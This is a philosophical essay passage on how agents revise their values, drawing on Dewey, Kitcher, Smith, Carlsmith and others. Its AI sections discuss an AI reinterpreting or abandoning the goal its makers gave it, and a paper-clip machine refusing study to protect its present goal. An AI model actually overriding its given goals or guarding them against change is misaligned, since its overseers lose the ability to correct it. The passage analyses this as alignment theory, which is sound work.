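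These comparisons can show that one view is better than another without showing that it is correct, and a third view may later replace both. Taylor quotes Alasdair MacIntyre, who expected that our beliefs about what makes an account the best so far would change in ways we can't predict. John Dewey and Philip Kitcher also judge progress by the problems people solve from their starting point, rather than by how close they are to a final end.

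Taylor's approach separates Marta's third change from Gandhi's pills. Marta found out something relevant that she had ignored, and she would have to ignore it again to return to supporting her brother unconditionally. Gandhi's pills don't correct any error, and a pill with the opposite effect would change him back just as easily. The approach is less decisive about Marta the avenger, who might say that she had finally seen through the elders. People who join a sect often say that their conversion ended their confusion, and they may be as confident as Pete. Taylor doesn't claim that reason can settle every such case, only that we can't know beforehand that it will fail.

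A series of real improvements may also lead to a loss that can't be seen in any single step. Ruth might correct one mistake after another about what she owes people, and each time become slightly less spontaneous with them. Every correction could be worth making, yet after thirty years she might be right about a great deal but poor company. To notice this, she would have to look back over all the changes, and she would judge them by the values she had by then.

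### A standard with very little in it

The defender can reply that Taylor has reintroduced a common standard. Removing contradictions, clearing up confusions and attending to relevant facts look like parts of a single method, and perhaps Ruth has to follow it in every revision. Such a standard is *thin*, because it covers how she should revise her values but not which values she should have.

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is a well-known candidate for a single standard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person begins with moral judgments made in suitable circumstances and looks for general principles that might accommodate them. Where judgments and principles conflict, she can adjust either. She can give up any particular judgment or principle while continuing to use the method.

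If every revision must be consistent and respond to reasons, then something like the strong reading is true. But this may not help the relocation claim, because a condition that every revision meets isn't necessarily something the agent values. People are awake whenever they make a considered decision, but they don't usually resist going to sleep. Similarly, Ruth might always respond to reasons when she revises her values without having the further goal of staying responsive to reasons. Even if she has that goal, it doesn't follow from what revision is.

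People also differ in how much they care about such standards. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, observes that many of us care whether our ways of thinking lead to truth, power over nature or happiness. He thinks only someone deeply conservative will care whether those ways of thinking meet the standards of evaluation built into our language. His point is about good reasoning in general, but it also applies to Ruth. She may want her moral views to be consistent because inconsistent views lead her to treat people unfairly. Consistency would then be a means for her rather than a final value, and she would drop it wherever it stopped helping.

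She could also replace a thin standard piece by piece. At twenty, she might count a moral view as consistent only if it follows from a few principles without exceptions. After facing hard cases, she might decide that this test makes her ignore important differences, and come to accept some conflicts she can't resolve. Later, she might begin to count her discomfort at a conclusion as a reason against it. The words "consistent" and "reason" would still describe her method, but she would have abandoned much of what she did at twenty.

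Marta's own method was to give up whatever two of her commitments counted against. The method stayed fixed throughout her story and the table left it out, but she need never have valued it as a standard, or even thought about it. If she did think about it, she might replace it in two stages. Having learned to hear both sides, she could start to count her neighbours' objections along with her own commitments. Later, out of equal concern, she could decide that one grave objection is enough reason to give something up.

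Perhaps some core would remain, such as responding to reasons of some kind. But the defender can't use a core this small to distinguish the peacemaker from the avenger, since both responded to reasons and the avenger's commitments may fit together better. To rule out the avenger, we would have to add something like equal concern for everyone, a moral value that Marta acquired only at the end and many people reject. A standard minimal enough to last through every change therefore can't protect against drift, because that protection requires content an agent could question.

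### Preferences about resolving conflicts

The same difficulty arises in artificial intelligence. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) criticises attempts to align AI systems by giving them a fixed representation of human values. One problem is that these values conflict. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that there is no common scale for measuring liberty against equality, or mercy against justice, so there are no correct weights to discover. Spizzirri argues that specifying *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how to resolve such conflicts, does not avoid the problem, because meta-preferences are themselves values and people disagree about them in the same way. If we appeal to a still higher level, we must either stop at an arbitrary choice or go on forever.

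Suppose Ruth settles conflicts between her values by asking what she would think after long reflection, while her sister asks what the people affected could accept. Ruth's sister may find solitary reflection self-absorbed, and Ruth may think that people sometimes accept what they shouldn't, so their disagreement about method is partly moral.

Spizzirri makes the same objection to specifying a procedure instead of a set of values. Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas all think that some kind of rational procedure determines what is right, but they disagree deeply about the results. Someone has to choose among them, and that choice needs defending like any other.

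The first part of this argument seems right, and it is the part that matters for the relocation claim. If a standard has enough content to settle conflicts between Ruth's values, she could come to doubt it for moral reasons. The second part is less convincing, because it depends on the assumption that only a higher level can support a meta-preference. Marta had no higher level to appeal to, and Ruth can likewise test her method against particular cases. If it repeatedly implied that she should neglect her sick son, she would have a reason to distrust it. Her choice of method can therefore be open to dispute without being arbitrary.

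Spizzirri allows agents to have standards, since every human mind works with some. The problem arises when a standard stops responding to the activity it governs. Retraining an AI system more often, or even continuously, doesn't solve this if the training always aims at the same formal target. Spizzirri contrasts such a system with one whose dealings with the world could also change the framework through which it understands values, and leaves open whether anyone can build one. The relocation claim implies that an agent that values growth must be like the first system, with a target that stays fixed while everything else changes. Marta is closer to the second, and her two possible futures show that such an agent could also turn out badly.

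A defender might still say that Marta was trying to live rightly the whole time, and she might well agree. But at the start she would have said that living rightly meant avenging insults, and by the end she thought it meant letting them pass, so "living rightly" may not have been a single standard.

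## Standards that stay the same in words while their content changes

If an aim as open as living rightly counts as a single goal, a person could replace all her moral views and still have the same goal, and the relocation claim would be true.

An agent might aim to do whatever is in fact good, or to hold the values it would endorse after reflecting. Both aims describe what the agent is looking for without specifying which actions or values fit that description.

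### Learning what a goal requires

A father wants to give his daughter the present she would like best. He plans to buy a violin, then learns that she would prefer a bicycle. His plan changes, but what he wants for its own sake doesn't. If Ruth's final value is to do what is right, her change of mind about foreigners might be similar, because she would have learned what her goal had required all along.

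London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, mention a model of this kind that Cyert and DeGroot developed in the 1970s. It treats uncertainty about one's values as uncertainty about an unknown number, which the agent estimates from evidence. Suppose Ruth can give money to the local library or to a hospital abroad. The library gift is worth 10. The hospital gift is worth 20 if foreigners count as much as her compatriots, but only 2 if they don't. At first she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they count equally, so the hospital gift's expected value is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2, or 7.4, and she chooses the library. After a year working with refugees, she puts the chance at 60 per cent, which raises the hospital gift's expected value to 12.8, and she chooses the hospital instead.

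Ruth's choice changed because she revised a probability, while the values in the calculation stayed the same. She has good reason to welcome evidence like this, since it helps her do better by the standard she already has. If all her revisions were like this, the strong reading would be true of her.

But the calculation assumes there is a fact about whether foreigners count equally. The daughter's tastes determine which present is best, and Ruth can discover what is right only if something determines that too. Otherwise her standard may be more like an old club's rule that members must dress respectably. In 1900 the rule required a hat, and today it allows jeans. Nobody has amended it, but it would be odd to say the members discovered that jeans had always been respectable.

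### How the meaning of a goal can shift

Totschnig argues that the meaning of any goal can shift, however precisely someone states it. An agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so its understanding of the goal will probably change as that picture develops. Totschnig takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether the things Bostrom's paper-clip machine makes are still paper clips if it has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If the machine decided they weren't, it would leave most of the universe alone.

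Petersen suggested that a programmer might avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size without mentioning what the objects are for. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on other terms, and ultimately on scientific theories. The definition of the metre, for instance, relies on the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second". If those theories turned out to be confused, the agent would have to reinterpret its goal or abandon it. We would be in this position if someone left us instructions about the "aether", the medium that physicists once thought carried light. We could read the instructions as their writers did and conclude that nobody can carry them out, or ask what the writers would have wanted had they known what we know. Judges face a similar choice when they interpret an old constitution.

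A defender of goal preservation can say that the agent still has the same goal in name. Totschnig answers that we can't predict how a learning machine will come to understand the words of its goal, so for practical purposes it decides for itself what its goal is. Bostrom is more hopeful. In a passage Totschnig quotes, he accepts that a machine's thinking about values might go through something like scientific revolutions, but he wants "an essentially unchanging final value" to guide it throughout, which the machine understands better as it learns.

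The father's purchase of a bicycle shows that an outcome can be unpredictable without any change of goal. A sailor who wants to protect whales and believes they are fish can keep his goal after learning that they are mammals, because he always meant those animals. The paper clips are a harder case, because the machine's original goal may not contain an answer to Petersen's question. If the machine decides that useless clips don't count, it has settled a question that the goal left open, without discovering what it meant all along or abandoning the goal. The opposite answer would have fitted the words just as well.

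Two machines that state their goal in the same words could differ on whether to risk such a change, depending on how they treat their present interpretation. Suppose each now counts useless clips as paper clips and foresees that studying the philosophy of language would change its mind. A machine that ranks futures by its present interpretation, much as realistic agents rank them by their present utility function, will refuse to study, because studying would lead to far fewer of the things it now calls paper clips. But a machine that wants to make whatever *really* counts as a paper clip, and regards its interpretation as a guess, will want to study first.

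### Whether a goal needs a higher value

Totschnig puts more weight on another argument, about whether a goal is valid rather than what it means. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has authority only because of some value or principle it is meant to further. The machine would therefore pursue a goal its makers gave it only if that goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

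What gives those values their authority? If each one must get it from a higher value, the argument starts the same kind of regress that troubled Frankfurt. If some values don't need a higher one, the machine's original goal might be one of them, since a final goal is one that doesn't depend on a higher value.

Totschnig doesn't say where values come from, but considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution and the agent's own will. In each case, Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values there. This is hard to accept in the last case, because an agent that wills to make paper clips seems to have found its value already.

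An agent can also notice that a goal lacks justification without giving it up. A man may admit that nothing justifies his devotion to a football team and still support it. The admission would give him a reason to stop only if he wanted all his goals to be justified. Totschnig's argument therefore works best for an agent that already wants to pursue whatever is really worth pursuing. Such an agent might well give up making paper clips, but the argument provides no reason to think it would give up that more general aim, which is the sort of fixed goal that the relocation claim predicts.

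### Why it can pay to refine values before choosing

An agent can have a reason to reflect on its values even if it doesn't value growth. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free evidence about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for values. Under their conditions, an agent that pauses to refine its values before choosing can expect to do strictly better than one that chooses straight away.

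In their model, refining an option means dividing it into more specific versions and evaluating each separately. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. Whatever one gains, the other seems to lose, until the two realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

Suppose Ruth has one free day a week. She values coaching a local youth team at 10 and volunteering for a refugee charity at 9, so she is about to choose coaching. Then she realizes that volunteering could mean teaching English, which she would value at 14, or sorting clothes alone in a warehouse, which she would value at 4. If the two were equally likely, 9 was a fair value for volunteering in general. But now that she has distinguished them, she can ask to teach and get 14 instead of 10.

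The example satisfies the main condition of the theorem, which London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle:

$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\right]$$

$U_0(A)$ is the agent's present valuation of option *A*, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values it will give to the two versions after refining, and *q* is the probability that *A* would take the first form. The principle requires the present valuation to equal the average valuation the agent expects to have later. For Ruth, this is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 4 = 9. The agent must also think it possible that the versions differ in value. The proof then relies mainly on the fact that the larger of two different numbers is greater than any average that gives some weight to both. Before refining, the agent can only accept the average, but afterwards it can choose the better version.

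The theorem is about refining the agent's current top-ranked option. Volunteering was Ruth's second choice, so refining it helps only if one version turns out better than coaching.

| Option she refines | Value of its versions | Best option before | Best option after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering, valued at 9 | 14 and 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Volunteering, valued at 9 | 9.5 and 8.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
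| Coaching, valued at 10 | 12 and 8 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Ruth won't usually know in advance what she will find. Suppose there is an even chance that the versions of volunteering are worth 14 and 4 or that both are worth 9. After refining, her best option will be volunteering at 14 or coaching at 10, which averages 12. The expected gain is 2, and if the time and effort of thinking it over outweigh that, she should coach. London and Mohseni show that when the expected gain from each refinement is smaller than the last and shrinks towards zero, an agent should continue only while the next expected gain is worth the time and effort.

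The reflection principle prevents the agent from counting any rise in its own enthusiasm as a benefit. If Ruth expected an hour of careful thought to raise her average valuation of volunteering from 9 to 12, and she trusted that thinking, she should already value it at 12. If she expected a pill to make her rate it at 20, she would still value it at 9 now. The principle would then fail, and the theorem wouldn't recommend the pill.

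But the principle is only about averages, which can be the same whether her values change through insight or by accident. Suppose both versions of volunteering are worth 9 to Ruth, and a blow to the head would make her rate one of them, at random, at 14 and the other at 4. The average would stay at 9 and the ratings would differ, so the formal conditions would hold. After the blow, she would choose the version she then rated at 14, but by her present values she would have given up something worth 10 for something worth 9.

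London and Mohseni exclude such cases by modelling only changes that come from "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses", not from experiences that transform what someone prefers. They need this restriction to measure the gain by the agent's later valuations. The restriction also means that the theorem gives nobody a reason to acquire values beyond her existing commitments.

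London and Mohseni recommend that agents treat their utility functions as provisional hypotheses. This kind of openness is compatible with goal preservation, since a machine with a fixed but vaguely stated goal would have the same reason to refine it, and would do so to achieve that goal more fully.

Refining can also remove the need for a rule to resolve conflicts between values. Suppose a friend asks Ruth's opinion of his novel, which is bad. Telling him so scores 8 for honesty and 3 for compassion, while avoiding the question scores 2 and 6. She doesn't know how to weigh honesty against compassion. Then she distinguishes two ways of telling him. A private talk with useful suggestions scores 9 and 7, and a blunt verdict over dinner scores 7 and −1. These average 8 and 3, as the reflection principle requires, and the private talk is better than evasion on both values. London and Mohseni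 prove that refinement has some chance of revealing such an option if the agent's uncertainty leaves room for one. It may also leave the dilemma unchanged, in which case Ruth would still need a way to weigh the two values.

### Whether caring about rightness is a fetish

Even if a person can have an open standard, it may be the wrong thing to care about. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about things like justice, equality and the well-being of others. He thought that someone whose motive is to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, has made a fetish of morality.

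Philosophers call the wish to do whatever is right a *de dicto* desire, and contrast it with a *de re* desire to do particular things that are in fact right. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains the difference with the sentence "I want a sloop" (a kind of sailing boat). The speaker may want any sloop at all, or one particular sloop. A woman who wants to do right *de dicto* may visit a lonely neighbour because visiting is the right thing to do. If her desire is *de re*, she visits because she wants to relieve his loneliness, which is what makes the visit right.

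Smith's argument begins with a lifelong libertarian whose values change when a friend convinces him that he ought to vote for the social democrats. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will now want to vote for them, and this new desire needs an explanation. Smith is arguing against externalists, who deny that a moral judgement by itself has to motivate anyone. He thinks they would have to say that the voter had wanted all along to do whatever was right. A good man who saves his wife rather than a stranger would then be doing it only because he believes that saving her is right, but Smith thinks a good man would care about her directly. In Smith's own view, judging that an action is right motivates a person to do it unless she is practically irrational, so no general wish to do right is needed.

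Bosco (2025) disputes that this defeats externalism, but its implications for the relocation claim matter more here. Suppose Ruth has one fixed moral value, doing what is right, and all her other moral concerns derive from it. She would then care for her ill son only because caring for him is right. This account would save the relocation claim, but it would misdescribe Ruth, since she would sit up with him at night without consulting her moral views.

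Lillehammer replies to Smith that the man who saves his wife isn't changing his values, so his case can't show what should motivate someone whose values are changing. A man who has always thought morality undemanding might come to believe that he must sacrifice everything he has. If at first only a general wish to do right moves him to make the sacrifice, that is hardly a fetish. Lillehammer also describes a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband and indifferent to his feelings, but who turns down an affair with someone charming because it would be wrong. A father who reports his son for murder, knowing that the son will be executed, may even be better for acting on a general wish to do right than on a direct desire to send his son to his death.

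In these cases the general wish takes over when direct concern is missing or points the other way. Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, gives it a role closer to growth. Good people sometimes reconsider even moral beliefs they haven't derived from other beliefs, and sometimes they ought to. Someone who cares about equality only for its own sake has no obvious motive to ask whether equality matters. A wish to follow the moral truth, whatever it is, would give her one.

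*Why de dicto desires are fetishistic* defends Smith. It follows the philosopher R. Jay Wallace in taking a fetish to be an interest in something that doesn't deserve it, and argues that rightness itself isn't a worthwhile goal. But people can want to be right because of what their mistakes do to others. A doctor who worries whether her diagnoses are correct hasn't made a fetish of correctness, because wrong diagnoses harm her patients.

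Lillehammer takes the charge to apply to someone whose *only* non-instrumental moral desire is to do whatever is right. Ruth can avoid it by caring about her son and about fairness for their own sakes while also wanting her moral views to be right.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly offers a test that separates the two kinds of motive. Two women, Diana de Dicto and Deirdre de Rey, have always behaved well. A very clever teacher then convinces both that morality requires something they have so far rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses and might say, "if this is wrong, I don't want to be right".

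Arpaly asks which motive deserves moral credit, but the test also shows what each woman protects. Diana's aim stays the same throughout, but it doesn't protect any of her decent habits. Anyone who can change her beliefs about morality can change what she does, much as anyone who controls the approved channel can redirect Hudson's corrigible agent. Deirdre is harder to corrupt but also harder to correct, because she would refuse even if the teacher were right. Arpaly grants that the good people we know have some of both motives. Ruth seems to be one of them. If someone gave her a clever argument for dropping her friends, her affection would make her look hard for a flaw in it, and her wish to be right would stop her from dismissing it without a hearing.

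### What reflection would endorse

If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, then "whatever is in fact good" has definite content, even if nobody knows what it is. Philosophers who doubt such facts exist often appeal to idealised reflection instead. On this view, something is valuable for Ruth if she would value it under ideal conditions, for example if she knew all the relevant facts, imagined them vividly and had removed the contradictions from her views. She can therefore be wrong now about what is valuable for her, even if there is no moral truth independent of her.

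In *The Moral Problem*, Smith proposed an ambitious version of this idea, that something is desirable if everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would converge on wanting it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith calls the attempt to show that anything meets this condition a failure. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each work out their views as carefully as they can and take account of the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon a contractualist, someone who bases morality on principles that people could agree to. We would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them started from credible premises, but we were supposed to learn that from convergence. Smith now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. If this works, everyone who reflects is subject to the same requirements,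 whether or not they converge.

Ruth might not mind if Singer and Scanlon never agree, as long as there is an answer to what *she* would endorse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was drawn to idealised reflection for a long time, but doubts that it picks out one result even for a single person. Ruth might arrive at different values if she had the same experiences and read the same books in a different order. Knowing all the facts might not prevent this, because she would still have to decide how much weight to give one value against another. Anyone who knew all the facts would also be so unlike Ruth that she might wonder whether to trust their judgement over her own.

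In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If he read it, he would say it had shown him a better way to live, but to him now, the change looks like brainwashing. Before he can use ideal reflection to decide what he values, he has to know whether it includes reading the novel.

A person could choose a method of reflection based on his present attitudes. But these may conflict, and his attitudes about method would be the one thing reflection could never correct. He could instead adopt the method he would choose after ideal reflection, but this is like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it by the best rule. It also isn't enough that people approve of a method after using it, since brainwashing can produce the same approval.

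Carlsmith accepts that different methods might agree about a lot. Probably none of the people Ruth could become through reflection would want to spend her life eating bricks. So reflection could show that some choices are mistakes and leave others open. Carlsmith concludes that people have to create their values partly by choosing them, and that they are free to reject even what an idealised version of themselves would want.

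None of this proves that a person's reflections wouldn't converge, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does. But suppose Ruth would come to care equally about everyone if she lived with refugees first and read moral philosophy afterwards, and would prioritize her family and friends if she did them in the opposite order. She would endorse either outcome once she had reached it. Aiming to hold the values she would endorse on reflection then gives her no reason to prefer either order. By choosing an order, she partly determines what her standard requires of her.

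### What an open standard protects

An open standard counts as a preserved goal only if something other than the agent's latest opinion determines what it requires. If moral facts determine it, or if every reasonable way Ruth could reflect would lead her to the same conclusion, she is like the father looking for the right present. The same goal guides all her revisions, and the strong reading is true of her. If reasonable reflection could lead her to different conclusions, she still has a goal, but it rules out only some ways of living and leaves her to choose among the rest.

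If "right" meant only whatever Ruth thought right at the time, she would be keeping the same words but not the same goal. Taking the drug of permanent contentment would then guarantee success, since every view she was content with would count as right. She refuses the drug, so she must mean something more by "right".

Someone with a genuine open standard would resist anything that made her worse at finding out what it requires, such as the drug, a head injury or a skilful liar. She would also protect her present moral views, but only against some kinds of change. Ruth would refuse a pill that made her approve of cruelty, because she thinks cruelty is very likely wrong and the pill is no evidence that it isn't. But she would have to listen to an argument for approving of cruelty, and if it convinced her, her wish to be right would give her no further reason to resist. If she still resisted,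 it would be out of direct concern for the people she might hurt.

Because its content can change, an open standard is a poor basis for prediction, even when it lasts. Someone who built a machine to do whatever is actually good could expect it to object to deception and to protect its ability to learn. But to know whether it would look after people, they would also have to know what it would come to believe is good.

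## Dewey and Kitcher on progress without a final end

Ruth's wish to be right assumes there is a right answer to find. The American philosopher John Dewey thought people could improve morally without any final good to aim at. If he is right, the second step of the relocation claim, that preferring some changes to others needs a standard, may be too strong.

### Growth as the only moral end

In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), Dewey complained that moral philosophers had argued for two thousand years about whether the highest good was happiness, holiness or something else, but had hardly asked whether a highest good existed. He suspected that they had inherited the idea from feudal society and from the belief in a bounded, orderly universe. Physicists had given up that belief, and he wanted moral philosophers to give up the idea of a highest good.

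Dewey starts from particular situations in which something is wrong and it isn't obvious what to do. A sensible person looks closely at the situation, works out where each course of action would lead, and treats her decision as a hypothesis until she sees the results. If the trouble is that a child is ill, his recovery is the supreme good in that situation, and it doesn't need to serve any higher end. General ideas such as health and justice help her work out what to look for, as medical knowledge helps a doctor examining a particular patient.

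On this view people revise their standards too. Dewey thought we have as much of a duty to develop our best standards as to live by the ones we have. He concluded that "growth itself is the only moral 'end'", and by growth he meant continually learning from experience and becoming better able to deal with what comes next. He also judged people by whether they were becoming better or worse, so a man who had been bad counted as good if he was improving.

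But we can't say which way someone is moving unless we can tell better from worse. If Ruth spends less time examining her conscience and more time with her friends, her sister may think she is improving while an old teacher thinks she is slipping, even if they agree on every fact about how she spends her days.

Dewey's remarks about health suggest that growth may not be a separate goal. He says nobody can seek health in general. People try to live healthily while doing other things, and a man who pursues health as a distinct end may become a fanatic or an invalid. Similarly, Ruth might grow by being fairer to a colleague or more patient with her son, without aiming at growth. "Growth" would describe how she does these things. She would then have no higher goal to preserve, and she would avoid the self-absorption she has begun to suspect in herself.

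### The expert burglar

Dewey later used growth as a test, which makes it look much more like a standard. In *Experience and Education* (1938), he answered the objection that growth can go in any direction: a man who takes up burglary may, with practice, grow into an expert burglar. Critics concluded that we have to say what growth should lead to.

Dewey replied that we should ask whether growth in one direction helps or hinders growth in general. Some experiences make people callous, or drill them so thoroughly in one skill that they can't cope with anything new. A spoilt child learns to expect that everyone will give way to him, and so misses chances to learn anything else. By contrast, a child who learns to speak can then learn from everyone who talks to her. Dewey left his readers to apply the test to the burglar, but he plainly expected the burglar to fail it.

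It isn't clear that he would. Emerson and Ayim take opposite sides on this in their joint article, *Dewey and Peirce on Curriculum and the Three R's* (1980), with Ayim as the critic. She imagines a burglar who studies business and computing to defraud companies, and who reads philosophy in the time she saves by not having a job. The burglar's social life needn't suffer either, since she and her colleagues could form a corporation, Heist and Company, with pensions and continuing education. She might even steal mistreated animals to give them better homes.

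Ayim adds that if burglary did hinder other kinds of growth, the same would be true of everything else. Studying mathematics, for example, takes time away from learning to pick pockets. If we don't mind this, it is because we already think mathematics matters more, which means we are using a standard other than growth.

Dewey could answer that using up time is different from closing off possibilities. Learning to read takes years, but it opens up far more than a child could otherwise have done with those years. That seems right about reading, but harder cases would require us to count possibilities, which is difficult without deciding which ones matter. By a simple count, learning to open twenty kinds of safe may add more possibilities than making a close friend.

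The test is also circular. Suppose a change counts as growth only if it leads to further growth, and suppose each of the burglar's jobs prepares her for a harder one. The rule is equally consistent with counting all her jobs as growth, since each then leads to further growth, and with counting none of them, since each then leads only to things that aren't growth. Requiring growth "in general" narrows the choice a little, because the burglar's work must also help her in other directions, but we still have to know which changes in those directions count as growth.

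Emerson argues in defence that burglary is parasitic, because a burglar succeeds only if most other people are trusting and responsible. He also reads Dewey as holding that what is good for an individual must be good for society. This fits *Reconstruction in Philosophy*, in which Dewey judges institutions by what they contribute to the growth of *every* member of society. Heist and Company fails that test if its victims lose opportunities to grow, however much its employees learn.

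This is a better answer to the burglar than the one Dewey gave in 1938, but it works because it brings in a concern for everyone. Similarly, when Dewey asks why we should prefer democratic and humane arrangements to harsh ones, the only reason he can find is that they give more people a better quality of experience. These moral commitments can't be derived from the idea of growth alone. Some people reject them, and Ruth did not always hold them, since she once thought she owed nothing to foreigners.

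### Whether the capacity to grow is the fixed goal

A defender of the relocation claim could reply that Dewey does have a fixed goal, the capacity for further growth. Dewey's statement that his test must apply universally is some evidence for this. If Ruth made this capacity her highest goal, she would refuse the drug of permanent contentment and avoid anything that would make her callous, as the relocation claim predicts.

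If Ruth's capacity to grow came first, she would also have a reason to avoid commitments. Dewey observes that someone who becomes a lawyer or a doctor grows more responsive to some things and relatively immune to others. Looking after an ill son also closes off many possibilities, so Ruth would have to ask whether nursing him opened up as many for her as it closed off. That would be a strange question to ask at his bedside, and putting her growth first conflicts with Dewey's own view that when a child is ill, his recovery is the supreme good.

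On a more modest reading, losing the capacity to grow is a warning sign. A person who notices that she has stopped learning from her mistakes has reason to think something has gone wrong, just as a doctor does when a patient stops eating, even though the doctor doesn't believe eating is the purpose of life. This reading fits the 1920 book better and leaves Ruth free to accept some loss of openness for her son's sake.

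In *A More Practical Pedagogical Ideal*, Ralston reports that Boyd Bode, Randolph Bourne, Allan Bloom and John Patrick Diggins all challenged Dewey's followers to name a proper end for growth. They feared that without one, children would be left with relativism and chaos. Malcolm Skilbeck, whom Emerson and Ayim quote, objected that Dewey's definition contains no criteria for telling good educational experiences from bad ones.

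The philosopher Richard Rorty thought asking for a criterion was a mistake, because it would cut the future "down to the size of the present". This is a reasonable objection to a detailed goal. If Ruth at twenty had described who she should be at fifty, she would have left out whatever she couldn't yet imagine. But she can ask how to recognise a wrong turn without planning the whole route. Ralston likewise thinks teachers can reasonably ask how to encourage growth in a classroom, while agreeing with Rorty that nobody can predict its direction.

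Naoko Saito defends Dewey by comparing him with Ralph Waldo Emerson, who thought of perfection as a process of becoming rather than a state anyone reaches. Ralston finds this answers the demand for a final end but doesn't tell a teacher what to do. Saito's defense also doesn't answer Ayim, since her burglar could go on becoming something new forever too.

Kohlberg and Mayer (1972), in *Development as the Aim of Education*, favor Dewey's approach over the romantic approach and the one that treats education as the transmission of a culture. They connect Dewey's approach with a psychology of cognitive development. Kohlberg is best known for the theory that moral reasoning develops through a fixed sequence of stages, which would give growth a direction. But even if all children reasoned in one way before another, psychologists would still have to show that the later way was better, since changes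 that follow a fairly regular order, such as those in aging arteries, aren't always improvements.

Ayim solves this by accepting a fixed aim. She prefers Charles Peirce, another founder of pragmatism, who held that inquiry aims at the truth. Dewey feared that a fixed aim would make people rigid, but Ayim points out that anyone who wants the truth has to test her beliefs against experience and give them up when they fail. Her reply is convincing about inquiry, but it gives Ruth a fixed aim in ethics only if there are truths about values for her to discover.

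### Progress from problems

The philosopher Philip Kitcher accepts much of Dewey's view but makes problems central to it. In a lecture at Temple University, he distinguished teleological progress, which is getting closer to a goal, from pragmatic progress, which is solving some of the problems of one's present state. A walker approaching a village makes teleological progress, while someone who mends a leaking roof makes pragmatic progress and can do so without any idea of the perfect house.

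Kitcher thinks progress in science is pragmatic. Thomas Kuhn had made a similar argument in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he compared the development of science to evolution. Species become better adapted without approaching a form set in advance, and Kuhn thought scientists likewise improve on earlier theories without necessarily getting closer to a complete truth about nature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, Kuhn's philosophy of science became more fully evolutionary towards the end of his career.

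The comparison also gives the relocation claim some support. In a 1977 essay, Kuhn listed five things that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought these values were permanent if described loosely, although scientists have understood and weighted them differently at different times. So scientists may need no endpoint and still share some lasting but rather vague standards.

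In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher applies the idea to three historical changes: the abolition of slavery, the widening of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. He treats slavery as a problem of exclusion, in which people who suffer complain and others ignore them. The enslaved had never stopped objecting, and progress came as more people with power began to take their objections seriously.

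Kitcher has written about John Woolman, a Quaker who worked in a shop in colonial New Jersey. In the 1740s his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, but according to his journal, it troubled him so much that he told his employer and the buyer, another Quaker, that slavery was inconsistent with Christianity. He spent much of his later life trying to persuade Quakers to free the people they held. In 1776, four years after he died, the Quakers' Philadelphia meeting barred its members from owning slaves.

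Kitcher thinks such changes have depended too much on chance and on unusual people like Woolman. He wants societies to look for moral problems deliberately, through discussions that include everyone affected, rely on the best available information and aim at an outcome they can all accept.

### Whose problems count

One objection is that we can't recognise a problem without a standard. American slaveholders, for example, considered it a problem that enslaved people escaped, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return them. If solving problems were enough for progress, this law would have been progress to the extent that it worked.

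Kitcher can reply that the law would never have survived a discussion that included the people it was meant to recapture. He is surely right, but he is assuming that their objections count. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Fuerstein (2025) raises a similar objection to the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who also explains progress in terms of solving problems. Fuerstein argues that Jaeggi can't say which changes are progress without favouring liberal values over their alternatives.

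A pragmatist can admit that every problem is a problem by some standard, but deny that the standard has to be permanent or cover everything. Woolman judged the sale by a Christian teaching that the buyer also accepted. He didn't need a picture of the ideal society or a principle for settling all moral questions. Later abolitionists could argue from natural rights without appealing to scripture. Each could see something was wrong by a standard they already had, and a succession of standards can reveal problems as well as a single one can.

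This explains how people recognise a problem, but it doesn't show that they will recognise the right ones. Many slaveholders were also Christians, and they quoted the Bible to defend slavery. Unlike them, Woolman was ready to treat the woman in front of him as a reason against an ordinary piece of business. If moral progress always depends on such readiness, a defender of the relocation claim might say that this readiness is the lasting standard.

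But what it requires has changed a great deal. People who agreed to hear the complaints of enslaved men often ignored those of women, and anyone who now wants to count the suffering of animals has to look for something other than complaints. Kitcher's method can itself be seen as a response to earlier ways of deciding moral questions, which left so many people out, and someone may find a fault in it too.

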